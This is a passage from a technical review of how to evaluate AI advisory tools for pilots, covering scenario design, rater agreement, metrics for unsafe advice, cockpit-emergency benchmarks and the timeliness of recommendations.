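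Beller and colleagues avoided the repetition problem by using pairs of similar scenarios. Munich airport has two parallel runways. They wrote one approach to the left runway and one to the right for each of three levels of difficulty, with matching winds and similar instructions from air traffic control. Each pilot flew one approach of every pair with the tool and the other without it. Matching scenarios is harder for diversions, because moving a failure to another part of the map changes which airports are in reach. Researchers may have to accept two scenarios that differ in difficulty and rely on counterbalancing to cancel the difference.

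### After a pilot catches a planted error

Noticing a planted error changes how a pilot approaches later flights. A pilot who finds that the tool recommended an airport full of diverted traffic will probably ask about traffic on the next flight, trust the tool less and suspect another trap. Changing the order of the flights doesn't solve this, because a pilot who has noticed one planted error can't go back to being unsuspecting.

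It also makes later comparisons between groups unfair, because only the pilots who noticed the error will be on their guard. If one version of the tool makes the error easier to spot, more of its users will be on their guard, and they may do better in the next scenario even if that version gives them no further help.

The simplest solution is to plant one error in the last scenario, as the diversion study did, but this gives only one observation per pilot. Researchers also have to keep the error secret until the last session is over, which takes some care when participants recruit their colleagues.

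The alternative is to use many short cases and several errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, an emergency medicine experiment, did this with a simulated AI so that its accuracy could be fixed at 75 percent. This design produced far more data from each of the 35 participants, but they may well have noticed that the tool was often wrong. Pilots who have seen a tool give good advice 99 times out of 100 could be much more trusting, and a study that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce that experience.

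### Writing scenarios

Developers who invent their own scenarios may unintentionally choose ones that suit their tool. Starting from real events helps prevent this. For the engine failure in the diversion study, the researchers searched the incident database of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and took the airport closure from one pilot's experience. Incident reports are also biased, because they are less likely to include problems that crews solved without difficulty. Pilots may also recognise a well-known accident and remember how it ended.

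Real weather is useful for the same reason. Paul and colleagues tested DLR's airport assistant on a flight from Stockholm to Rome with a jammed rudder, which limits the crosswind for landing to 15 knots. They used archived weather from 21 December 2023, when there were strong winds over Germany. The winds naturally ruled out some airports along the route, and the weather reports from different airports were consistent with each other, which is difficult to achieve with invented weather.

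The scenario also has to leave the pilot with a decision to make. Paul and colleagues avoided failures that call for landing as soon as possible, because pilots would go to the next suitable airport and hardly use the tool. Their study therefore provides no evidence about time-critical emergencies, as they acknowledge. Beller and colleagues similarly needed moderately difficult approaches, because pilots fly an easy approach well without help and recognise one that is bound to become unstable long before the tool warns them. The researchers adjusted the difficulty by changing the wind, the speeds that air traffic control required and the point where the aircraft joined the final descent. Afterwards they asked the pilots how often they met something comparable at work. All of them had experienced the hardest type at least from time to time.

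A trial run with other pilots brings out questions the researchers have not thought of. Before the main diversion study, two pilots tried the closed-airport scenario, and both asked which airport their company would prefer. The researchers then prepared a standard answer. Without one, they would have had to improvise and might have given participants different facts. However, both pilots had already discussed the scenarios in the focus group, so they could not show how someone would react on first seeing them. Pilots who are new to the scenarios are better for testing this.

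A set of scenarios should mix good advice, disputable advice and planted errors. If the tool is always right, the study can't distinguish pilots who accept everything from pilots with good judgement, and if it is often wrong, pilots soon learn to ignore it. Disputable advice can show whether pilots keep a reasonable preference when the tool recommends a different airport, but only if competent pilots really do disagree about which airport is best. The diversion study included one case of disputable advice, the heart attack over the Atlantic, but nearly all the participants turned out to agree with the tool's advice.

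Some flights should be uneventful. Pilots in a simulator expect something to break, and if something breaks on every flight, they will be more prepared for it than they would be in normal operations. Uneventful flights also reveal false alarms. The SafeTeam software produced only two warnings in 24 approaches, and one of them was for a stable approach.

Each uneventful flight either lengthens the session or replaces a flight that would have tested the advice. Beller and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each approach and its questionnaire, and a session with six approaches, a practice run, the briefing and the interview took over three hours.

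### Training and crew size

A good tool will look bad if pilots are still learning its controls during the test. Beller and colleagues sent out an information leaflet, then gave each pilot a 15-minute briefing and a practice flight. A separate baseline group needs just as much practice, or the researchers will be measuring the effect of training along with that of the tool. Nine pilots in the diversion study said that a display already used in normal flight is easier to handle in an emergency. A tool that appears only when something goes wrong may therefore need more training before it can be tested fairly.

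The content of the training matters as much as its length. Pilots learn to trust a tool that is right in every practice case, but they learn to check it if the instructor shows it making a mistake. Either approach may be reasonable, depending on how an airline would introduce the tool, but readers cannot interpret the results unless the researchers report what they told the pilots.

Many studies test pilots one at a time because pairing them halves the number of decisions, from fourteen to seven in a study with fourteen pilots. Paul and colleagues point out that a second pilot makes the first less likely to see only what fits their expectations, or to fixate on one airport and overlook the rest. Testing pilots alone therefore probably exaggerates the harm that bad advice would do in a normal two-pilot cockpit. But this isn't certain, because a first officer may be even less willing to object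 when the captain and the tool agree.

One compromise is to have an instructor play the first officer from a script. Each session then needs only one participant, who still has someone to talk to and share the work with. But the instructor must behave the same way every time, so the study cannot show whether a real first officer would have caught the mistake.

### From the video call to the real aircraft

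More realistic equipment costs more and is not always better for the question at hand. Each setting leaves something out:

| Setting | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Video call | Reaching experienced pilots anywhere | Flying the aircraft, usually hands-on use of the tool |
| Desktop simulator | Many pilots, identical conditions, low cost | Motion, some cockpit equipment, often the second pilot |
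| Full-motion simulator | Dangerous failures in a realistic cockpit | Real danger, and most of the people outside the cockpit |
| Real aircraft | Noise, movement, real traffic and weather | Dangerous failures, identical conditions for every pilot |

Paul and colleagues ran their study by video call with 14 pilots, who averaged 15,600 flight hours but did not have the software needed to operate the tool directly. The calls were enough to find out which functions the pilots liked, but not whether they could use them while flying an aircraft with a jammed rudder.

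When a study asks pilots to choose between airports, a simulator's lack of motion probably matters less than its lack of other people. On a real diversion, the crew talks to air traffic control, the airline and the cabin crew, any of whom may have information that the tool lacks. A full-motion simulator leaves this out too, unless someone plays all those roles. *Beyond Recommendations* reports that its setup had only a rudimentary version of this communication, and suggests studying incident reports once such tools are in service.

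Stanford and the US Air Force have used both a full-motion simulator and a real aircraft. Their assistant runs on an iPad and, like LeRAAT, searches the manuals for passages that fit the problem. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that the simulator was for rare or cascading failures too dangerous to attempt in flight. In the flight test, 24 pilots from the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios written for it, with and without the assistant. The aim was to measure workload, decision-making and how well pilots could diagnose failures that are hard to interpret.

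It is unclear from this description whether each pilot flew both scenarios with and without the assistant, or had the assistant in only one of them. If it was only one, the researchers would have needed to swap the scenarios between pilots, as in the table of four groups above. FlightGlobal describes the pilots as test pilot students. They are learning to evaluate aircraft and equipment, so they may question the software more than an airline crew would.

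The researchers promised a paper but do not appear to have published one by December 2026. They have since built a new version of the assistant that talks to pilots and can process images, so the paper's results will be for an older version.

### Workload, awareness and eye movements

Most of these studies also measure the pilots' workload and how well they understood the situation. These measures are secondary because a pilot can fly to the wrong airport while feeling relaxed and well informed.

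The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a flight, pilots rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the original method, each pilot also compares the six in pairs to decide how much weight each should have. Many researchers skip this and take the plain average, with the performance rating turned so that a higher number always means a higher load:

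workload = (sum of the six ratings) / 6

One workload score for a whole flight can hide the two minutes in which the pilot was overwhelmed. Pilots also use the scale differently, which is another reason to compare each pilot's scores with and without the tool. A low score can be a bad sign, because a pilot who has stopped checking the tool's advice has less to do. In the SafeTeam study, average workload on a scale from 0 to 20 was 7.9 with the tool and 6.5 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

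Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The best-known test of it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Researchers freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the pilots, for example, how much fuel is left or which airports are still within reach. They compare the answers with the facts.

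SAGAT measures awareness only at the moments when the simulator stops, and the interruption may disturb the decision under study. Pilots also score better if they memorise figures, although a good display may make this unnecessary. The questions can also remind pilots of information they might otherwise have overlooked. For example, a pilot who has just been asked about traffic at nearby airports is unlikely to forget it when choosing where to land. Researchers can't use SAGAT in a real aircraft because they can't pause the flight.

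Asking pilots how aware they felt is easier, but the SafeTeam results show that their answers can mislead. Beller and colleagues asked four pilots three questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 11. The average rating was 9.6 with the tool and 8.2 without it (p = 0.01). Yet the software missed seven of the eight unstable approaches in the study and gave almost no warnings, so the pilots can hardly have learned much from it. Perhaps they took the lack of warnings as a sign that all was well, and felt more aware because they were falsely reassured. With so few pilots, the order in which they flew could also explain the difference. SAGAT would have been a better test, because it compares what pilots believe about the situation with what is true.

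Eye tracking records where pilots look, for how long and in what order, without interrupting them. DLR used it for both AIR-DA and the teaming display. If a pilot never looked at the weather at the recommended airport, that is strong evidence that the pilot did not check it on the display. Looking at information is not strong evidence that the pilot took it into account, because a pilot can look straight at a 20-knot crosswind without connecting it to the jammed rudder. A long look may mean careful thought or confusion, and a new display will attract attention because it is new. Eye tracking also misses whatever pilots hear over the radio or already know.

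## What counts as a relevant recommendation

Advice is relevant if it fits the present situation, is safe to follow and concerns a decision the pilot still has to make. After the hydraulic failure, recommending airport C meets all three conditions. Recommending the airport with the best hospital would suit a medical emergency, and advising the crew to report the failure to air traffic control is irrelevant if they have already done so.

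### Correctness, acceptability, usefulness and acceptance

Correctness concerns the facts and calculations behind the advice. A tool can get both right and still recommend an unsafe airport. Suppose it rates the three airports on each measure, giving 1 to the best of the three and 0 to the worst, and takes the plain average:

| Airport | Distance | Fuel | Stopping margin | Crosswind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
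| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The tool recommends A, where a slightly long touchdown would use up the runway. Every figure is right, but distance and fuel both favor a short flight, so the average counts the same advantage twice and lets it make up for a dangerous stopping margin. In DLR's airport assistant, Paul and colleagues also weighted their criteria equally, but combined them with TOPSIS, which ranks options by how close they are to the best value on each measure and how far they are from the worst. Standard TOPSIS ranks C first on these same four measures.

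An option is acceptable if qualified judges would defend it as a reasonable choice, even if they would have chosen another. The reference set for a scenario lists the options that independent experts judged acceptable. Whether a recommendation is relevant depends on when it is given. An airport in the reference set remains acceptable after the aircraft has flown too far to reach it, but recommending it is no longer relevant.

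Advice is useful if it improves the decision or makes it easier, and it is accepted if the pilot follows it. Advice can be useful without being accepted. In *HARVIS* (Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues, 2022), eight professional pilots tried a diversion tool in an A320 simulator. All eight considered the tool useful, and seven said they would use it in operations. *HARVIS* describes six choices of airport after an engine failure, and only one was the airport that the tool ranked first. Two pilots chose the second and third airports on the list because their runways were longer. Two flew further to airports that they knew and that had maintenance hangars, and one continued to a big airport to be sure of finding mechanics.

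This tool would therefore score well on a questionnaire and poorly on a count of accepted recommendations, but neither measures whether the airport at the top of the list was a good one. Much of the published evidence on DLR's tools comes from questionnaires. González Cabeza and colleagues report workload and opinions of the app's features, and Djartov and Würfel (2025) report in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* that pilots found IPAS helpful.

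### Four hard cases

Sometimes the pilot has already done what the tool recommends. If the landing gear is down, advice to lower it is correct but irrelevant, since there is nothing left to decide. If the crew is already flying towards B but has the fuel to go to C instead, the decision is still open, and the crew is expected to reconsider it in the check step of FOR-DEC. Advice to land at B is then relevant and may be useful as confirmation. Raters should judge relevance by whether the pilot could still change course, rather than whether the pilot has privately decided. They can establish this from the fuel and position.

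A tool may also recommend a safe option that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth airport, D, is 340 nautical miles away, leaves 4.0 tonnes of fuel, and has a stopping margin of 1,200 metres and a crosswind of 10 knots. A landing there would be safe, but C is better on every measure. D does not fit the situation as a first choice, although it might be a sensible fallback if C closes. Raters who reject such an option should have to name the better one. Otherwise they may be reporting a local habit, like the focus group that ruled out Casablanca, which 31 of 32 pilots later chose.

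An unfamiliar airport may be better than the usual one, and recommending it is then relevant even if no expert thought of it. A tool may help most in these cases because, according to DLR, crews short of time settle for airports they know. But the crew has to read up on an unfamiliar airport's approach and surrounding terrain while dealing with a failure. Raters should count that time against the airport but not exclude it.

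Finally, sound advice can turn out badly. If B's crosswind was within limits and the forecast was steady, recommending B was relevant even if a sudden gust forced the crew to abandon the landing. If the forecast gave a 30 percent chance of strong gusts, the raters should take that into account whether or not the gusts came, and they should give no extra credit to advice that didn't account for the risk but worked out anyway.

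Raters should also judge a recommendation by what the crew could have found out in time, because advice has to fit the actual situation. In the 2024 diversion study, the tool ranked Hanover first because it had no traffic data, but one radio call would have revealed the traffic problem. Researchers can record separately whether the tool had the missing fact, so that developers know whether to fix the data or the ranking.

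### How far experienced pilots disagree

Scoring recommendations is difficult because experts don't always agree on the right airport. Schmitz and Buch (2023), in *DLR-Projekt NICo*, put two diversion scenarios to eleven airline pilots, most of them also instructors, with a median of 8,500 flight hours. Each pilot worked alone in a conference call, asked for whatever information they wanted and thought aloud. The researchers froze the flight at the moment of the failure, so there was no time pressure.

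In one scenario, an A320 flying from Dublin to Vigo in Spain loses one of its hydraulic systems over the Bay of Biscay. Once the crew lowers the landing gear, they cannot raise it again, and the extra drag commits them to one region. All eleven pilots ruled out Vigo because of fog. Four chose Lisbon, the planned alternate, and others chose Porto, Zaragoza or Nantes. One pilot preferred Nantes because it was well away from the bad weather around Vigo. Another ruled it out because of the wind, since the failure had disabled the nosewheel steering and one thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing.

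The other scenario offered no good airport. Just before landing at Dublin, the slats on the front of the wings jammed, which increased fuel consumption when fuel was already short. Two pilots chose Dublin and two chose Manchester. Others ruled out Dublin because of poor visibility or standing water on the runway, and Manchester because of its distance or forecast fog. So the pilots disagreed about which airports were acceptable as well as which was best.

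Much of this disagreement came from different priorities. One pilot would rather accept somewhat worse weather than fly another 15 minutes, while another would fly further for a long runway. When nine of the pilots ranked nine criteria for the hydraulic failure, they placed the availability of a backup, such as a second runway, anywhere from first to eighth. The pilots also used the landing tables differently. With the jammed slats, most calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, but two included it. Because their assumptions differed, one pilot sometimes calculated that a runway was long enough when another found it too short.

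Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. One pilot rejected Shannon after misremembering the length of its runway, and another never considered Belfast because it was off the edge of the on-screen map. Researchers who build a reference set from such answers should correct these mistakes and ask again, so that only differences of judgement remain. Schmitz and Buch concluded that pilots will not always agree on the safest option. They suggest colouring airports on a map by fixed criteria instead of ranking them.

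Pilots agree more when they have less information to interpret. In *Wings of Wisdom*, Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies analysed a survey of 46 people with A320 ratings for DLR's IPAS. Quintero Guzman and colleagues apparently used the same survey later to train their model. The airports had made-up two-letter names and the aircraft had no fault, so familiarity and maintenance could not affect the participants' choices. Many scenarios produced a clear favourite, even though the designers had chosen values close to the safety limits. In a few, the top two airports were close.

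The pilots' preferences correlated most strongly with the stopping margin (0.94 on average), followed by fuel (0.62) and distance (0.38). This suggests that pilots do not weight the criteria equally, although the correlations also depend on how much each measure varied within the scenarios.

### Choosing a yardstick

Written procedures are the most objective standard for judging advice. The manufacturer has developed them for the particular aircraft, anyone can look up the relevant line, and two raters will usually reach the same verdict. Procedures can also expose advice that sounds sensible but is wrong for this type of aircraft. However, they rarely determine which airport to choose in a diversion. A manual may only give a crosswind limit or an instruction to land as soon as possible. Captains may also depart from the rules in an emergency when safety requires it, so advice that breaks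 a rule is not always bad.

A panel of experts can consider factors that no manual lists, and it can include several good answers in its reference set. But its judgments depend on who its members are, and a senior captain may sway the discussion. If Schmitz and Buch's eleven pilots had formed a panel, it would have approved some airports that several of them considered unsuitable.

Unaided pilots' choices show what competent people do in the same scenario under the same pressure, and whether the tool has anything to add. Researchers must observe these choices in a separate group or on a separate flight, because pilots cannot reliably say afterwards what they would have chosen without the tool. When Bejarano and colleagues asked their eight pilots this question, only three gave a direct answer.

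The trouble with this yardstick is that it turns common mistakes into right answers. A tool that finds an airport better than the pilots' favourite will lose marks for it. Researchers also need a rule for combining different preferences into one answer. Djartov and colleagues counted a first place in full, a second place as a half and a third place as a third. Suppose 20 pilots give airport X 10 first places and 10 third places, and give airport Y 9 first places and 11 second places:

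score of X = 10 + 10/3 = 13.3

score of Y = 9 + 11/2 = 14.5

X is the most popular first choice, but Y becomes the "correct" answer. The researchers then used these scores to label 988 new scenarios for training a model, based on how similar each scenario was to the twelve in the survey.

The last way to judge a recommendation is by the outcome in the simulator. The purpose of the advice is a safe landing, which researchers can measure without a panel of experts, and a full flight may reveal problems the experts did not foresee. But the outcome of one flight depends heavily on luck, and the simulator contains only the hazards programmed into it. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by simulating many flights to each airport with different winds and traffic. If 99 of 100 flights to C end safely and only 90 of 100 flights to A do, that is useful evidence in favor of C, provided the simulated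 conditions are realistic.

The four yardsticks fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Evaluators can use procedures and performance limits to identify unsafe advice, and a panel can judge the options that remain. Unaided choices and repeated simulations can then show where the panel may have been wrong.

### Scoring the advice step by step

A scoring procedure based on a panel could run as follows:

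1. Researchers save the situation as it was when the tool gave its advice, including the weather, fuel, fault messages and notices. They add whatever the crew could have learned in time by asking, and remove everything that happened later.
2. Each rater, working alone, lists the airports they would accept. They do this before seeing any advice, because a rater who starts from the tool's choice may only look for objections to it. The lists form a first version of the reference set.
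3. Researchers mix the tool's recommendations with options that pilots chose and a few deliberately poor ones, and write them all in the same form. Raters do not know where an option came from or how the flight ended. They may accept a good airport that none of them had listed.
4. Raters grade each recommendation 3 if it is among the best available, 2 if it is acceptable, 1 if it is safe but clearly worse than another option, and 0 if it is irrelevant or unsafe.
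5. Raters record separately whether following the advice would be unsafe, and why. A single "yes" is enough to prompt a check against the manual and the performance figures.
6. Researchers measure how far the raters agreed, and only then let them discuss their differences. They keep the original grades.

Putting all recommendations in the same format hides their source, but it also removes the explanation a language model gives with its advice. Researchers should check that explanation separately, because the model may recommend a good airport for a false reason. They should also test the model on each situation several times, because it may give different answers to the same question.

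Raters can agree often just by chance. If two raters each accept 80 percent of the recommendations at random, they will agree on 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose each rater accepts 40 of 50 recommendations. They both accept 36 and both reject 6, so they agree on 42, or 84 percent:

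κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

If two raters would agree on 68 percent of recommendations by chance, an agreement of 84 percent is only halfway from chance to perfect. Raw agreement can mislead even more when raters flag unsafe advice, because such advice is rare. If each rater flags 2 of 50 recommendations and they both flag only one of the same ones, they agree on 96 percent of the recommendations, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.48. Researchers should therefore list every flagged recommendation as well as reporting kappa.

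Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters and with missing grades. It compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

On a graded scale, Krippendorff's alpha can count a 3 and a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 3 and a 0, whereas the basic form of kappa counts both disagreements equally. Krippendorff recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

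Low agreement between raters can result from carelessness or a vague scale, but it can also reflect real disagreement among experts, as it did over Dublin and Manchester. More training would not resolve that disagreement and might just teach the raters to share one view. It is better to mark such options as disputed and report the tool's results with and without them.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool gives 50 recommendations in 20 events. The raters find 40 of the recommendations acceptable (a grade of 2 or 3) and 2 unsafe. The tool gives at least one acceptable recommendation in 16 of the events.

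precision = acceptable recommendations / all recommendations = 40/50 = 80%

event coverage = events with an acceptable recommendation / all events = 16/20 = 80%

unsafe rate = unsafe recommendations / all recommendations = 2/50 = 4%

Precision and coverage happen to be equal here, but they measure different things. A tool that lists every airport within range will cover nearly every event, but with low precision. Giving advice only in easy cases can keep precision high while leaving crews without help when they need it most. In this example, the crews in four events received no acceptable advice.

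Counting by event also changes the unsafe rate. If the two unsafe recommendations came in different events, one event in ten included unsafe advice. Their position in the list matters too, because an unsafe airport ranked first is more dangerous than one ranked third, below two good ones.

It is tempting to summarise all this in an average grade. Compare the tool with another that also gave 50 recommendations:

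| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 (among the best) | 25 | 23 |
| Grade 2 (acceptable) | 15 | 17 |
| Grade 1 (safe but poor) | 8 | 10 |
| Grade 0 (all unsafe) | 2 | 0 |
| **Average grade** | **2.26** | **2.26** |
| **Precision** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Unsafe rate** | **4%** | **0%** |

The two tools have the same average and the same precision. Tool 1's two extra excellent recommendations offset its two unsafe ones, but a crew that follows unsafe advice gains nothing from good advice given to other crews. A large negative grade for unsafe advice would separate the two tools, but enough excellent recommendations could still outweigh it. A separate limit on unsafe advice avoids this problem.

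### Making safety a condition of success

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, and a single safety violation fails a run. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, reading instruments and setting switches, while an imaginary colleague flies. The 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire, take place in two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44.

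A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal of the task and breaks no safety rule at any point. The 73 tasks contain 259 such rules, all taken from the aircraft's handbooks. After an electrical fire, for example, the model must not let in outside air until the fire is out. It fails if it opens the vents too early, even if it closes them again. To check the tasks, the researchers required that a program that did nothing score zero and that a reference solution achieve every goal safely. This is a good check for diversion scenarios too.

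The researchers ran 12 models three times on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate, 72.6 percent, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4 percent of the tasks. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The tested models had no access to the emergency checklists, so a tool that can consult the manual might do considerably better.

The safety condition lowered the success rates only slightly. The models broke a safety rule in 296 of the 2,628 runs, but in 276 of those they also left the task incomplete, so only 20 runs failed because of the safety condition alone. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a model's failures are. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max had almost the same success rate (59.4 and 58.9 percent), but Gemini broke a safety rule in 1 of its 219 runs and Qwen did so in 21. The number of violations needs to be reported next to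 the success rate, even when safety is a condition of success.

The test also shows the value of judging recommendations against the aircraft's handbook. Several models made the same mistakes for reasons that were plausible in general but wrong for the aircraft. For example, while restoring power after an electrical fire, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery off on the grounds that the fire procedure required it, which contradicts the Cessna's handbook. A rater who did not know the aircraft well might have found that explanation convincing.

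### Examining software like a trainee controller

Air traffic control has a stricter form of expert grading. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the basic training course of NATS, the British air traffic control provider, to test AI agents. The course follows the UK regulator's legal requirements. An instructor watches as the AI agent directs simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen.

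The instructor writes a report on each exercise and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. Coordination means handing aircraft over to neighbouring sectors as agreed. The course also covers communication and human factors, but the researchers left these out for the software. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no pass mark or average, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency. Isolated small errors are unlikely to cause a fail, but a pattern of errors may.

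Two systems were tested in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. The developers used the written comments to improve Hawk, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. In August 2025, Hawk was satisfactory in every area except safety.

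Neither system had let two aircraft get too close, but both failed on safety because controllers must *ensure* separation by giving instructions that stay safe even if a pilot reacts slowly or the wind changes. For Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. The equivalent failure in a diversion is recommending an airport that works only if the forecast is exactly right.

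To test the grading itself, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently assess the same 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of software. They measured agreement with rank correlations instead of kappa or alpha. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ranked the performances in the same order. Agreement was always clearly lower when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, so chance does not explain it. The instructors were also about as consistent for software as for trainees. But a correlation of 0.59 still reflects considerable disagreement, which is a good reason to use several raters and require written reasons.

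### What to settle before pilots take part

Tests like these can show whether a tool is ready for a study with pilots. If developers set a limit on unsafe advice in advance and the tool exceeds it, they can fix the tool without taking up the time of experienced pilots, who are hard to recruit. The tests can also show whether the tool gives the same advice each time and whether it recommends airports whose runways are too short.

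The results also help researchers interpret the later pilot study, because knowing which recommendations are good lets them tell whether a pilot was right to reject one. Researchers can also plant errors that the tool really makes, which is more realistic than inventing errors.

But these tests reveal little about how a crew will use the advice. In *AeroCopilotBench*, the pilot flying gives one instruction at the start and never intervenes, and Hawk and Falcon control the traffic without a human partner. Yuan and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that a model is safe in real operations. A 4 percent unsafe rate could lead to little harm or a great deal, depending on how easily pilots can tell the unsafe advice from the rest. In the worked example, the researchers could test this by building simulator scenarios around the two unsafe recommendations.

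## Whether advice arrives in time

A recommendation is timely if the pilot can notice it, check it and carry it out before the chance to act has passed. Researchers can express this as the time to spare:

time to spare = time available − (software + noticing + checking + carrying out)

The time available runs from when a decision becomes necessary to the last moment when acting on it still works. The software's response time is only one of the four terms in brackets. The pilot's decision time usually includes noticing and checking the advice. The advice can still come too late even if one of these two times is short.

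Suppose the crew with the hydraulic failure has 240 seconds before it must turn towards airport B. A fast tool names B after 5 seconds but gives no figures, so the pilot has to look up the runway, fuel and wind in separate apps. A slower tool takes 40 seconds and shows these figures with their sources.

| Seconds | Fast tool | Slow tool |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 40 |
| Noticing | 10 | 10 |
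| Checking | 150 | 60 |
| Carrying out | 45 | 45 |
| **Time to spare** | **30** | **85** |

The faster tool answers 35 seconds sooner but leaves the pilot 55 seconds less after checking its answer. With only 180 seconds available, a pilot using the slower tool would still have 25 seconds left, while a pilot using the faster one would have to cut the check short or miss the turn.

The checking term should be the time an adequate check takes, which researchers can measure beforehand by asking other pilots to verify everything. If they instead used the time each participant spent checking, advice would look most timely when pilots followed it without checking. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. If the time to spare is negative, pilots cannot adequately verify the advice, even if the manual requires it.

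Some systems are designed for pilots to act on advice without checking it. When two airliners get dangerously close, a collision-avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they learn to obey at once. The simulations in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) assume that pilots respond to the first instruction in five seconds and to later ones in three, based on figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those delays would be far too short for a diversion, where the pilot is supposed to weigh the advice.

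*Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) reports a NASA study of how much warning drone pilots need. Sixteen military pilots steered simulated drones away from other aircraft. In 75 encounters, the first valid alert came less than 20 seconds before the predicted loss of safe separation, and separation was lost in 40 of them. Many of these alerts were late because the other aircraft had suddenly changed course, so the pilots often had little chance of preventing the loss. Extra warning beyond 20 seconds made little difference.

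More warning time helped pilots less when they had no guidance on how to use it. With 70 to 80 seconds of warning, pilots lost separation in 9 of 36 encounters when their display only gave alerts, and in 8 of 96 when they used one of three displays that also showed which headings and altitudes were safe.

### What a shorter decision time means

After the engine failure in the 2024 diversion study, pilots with AI decided faster than those without it. The tool may have helped them prepare, so that they had less left to find out, or it may have led them to check less. Decision time alone does not distinguish a pilot who studied airport B ten minutes before the failure from one who accepts it because it is at the top of the list.

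Researchers need other records to tell these apart:

| Record | If the pilot was better prepared | If the pilot checked less |
|---|---|---|
| Activity before the failure | Had already looked at B | Had not looked at B |
| Displays opened and radio calls made | Key facts checked, some of them earlier | Key facts never checked |
| Questions after the decision, with the screen blank | Knows B's crosswind and why C was worse | Knows only that the tool chose B |
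| Decision time when the advice contains a planted error | Longer, because something does not fit | As short as with good advice |

No single record settles the matter. A prepared pilot can miss a planted error, especially if it concerns something that changed after the preparation.

A longer decision time is just as ambiguous, because the pilot may be checking carefully or struggling with the controls. One of the NASA displays had an arrow that pilots could rotate to test a new heading. Mueller and colleagues suspect that some pilots spent too long searching with it, and two encounters ended in a loss of separation because the pilot acted too slowly.

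Timing each stage separately shows which stages take longest. *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations* (Fern, Rorie and colleagues, 2018) lists the moments when the alert appears, the pilot asks air traffic control for permission to manoeuvre, the controller agrees, the pilot starts entering the manoeuvre, and the pilot sends it to the drone. For a diversion, researchers could also record when the pilot first opens another source to check the advice.

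Researchers can also hold the timing of one stage constant. In *ATCion* (2026), a virtual-reality study of icons that illustrate controllers' instructions, every visual aid appeared two seconds after the controller began to speak, so differences in computer speed could not affect the comparison between displays.

### Advice on request and unprompted advice

A pilot who has to ask for advice can choose a quiet moment, but must first realise there is something to ask about. Unprompted advice can reveal a problem the pilot has missed, but it also causes interruptions and false alarms.

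Asking for help also takes some effort. *Piloting Planetarium Visualizations with LLMs during Live Events in Science Centers* (2026) describes presenters who tried two versions of an AI assistant, one that waited for a request and one that acted unprompted. Three preferred the first because it was more predictable, and one preferred the second. But having to remember the trigger for the first version added to the presenters' mental load, even though no one's safety depended on their work.

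In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues from MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs compared the two forms with 23 volunteer pilots at a desktop simulator. The volunteers included a larger share of private pilots and a smaller share of airline pilots than the US pilot population, so the results apply less directly to airline crews.

One group of pilots had LISA, a program that reads the aircraft's speed, position and engine data and compares them with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It gives short written and spoken alerts without waiting for a question. The other group could ask questions of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, by text or voice. The model could search the aircraft's manuals, flying videos and runway information. The researchers assigned pilots to the groups at random and told them only that they would evaluate one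 of two automated assistants.

Each pilot flew alone in a fully loaded Beech G36 light aircraft taking off from the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado, in extreme heat. In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700, and pilots could pass only by abandoning the take-off. In the LISA group, 80 percent of pilots did so, while every pilot in the language-model group took off and crashed.

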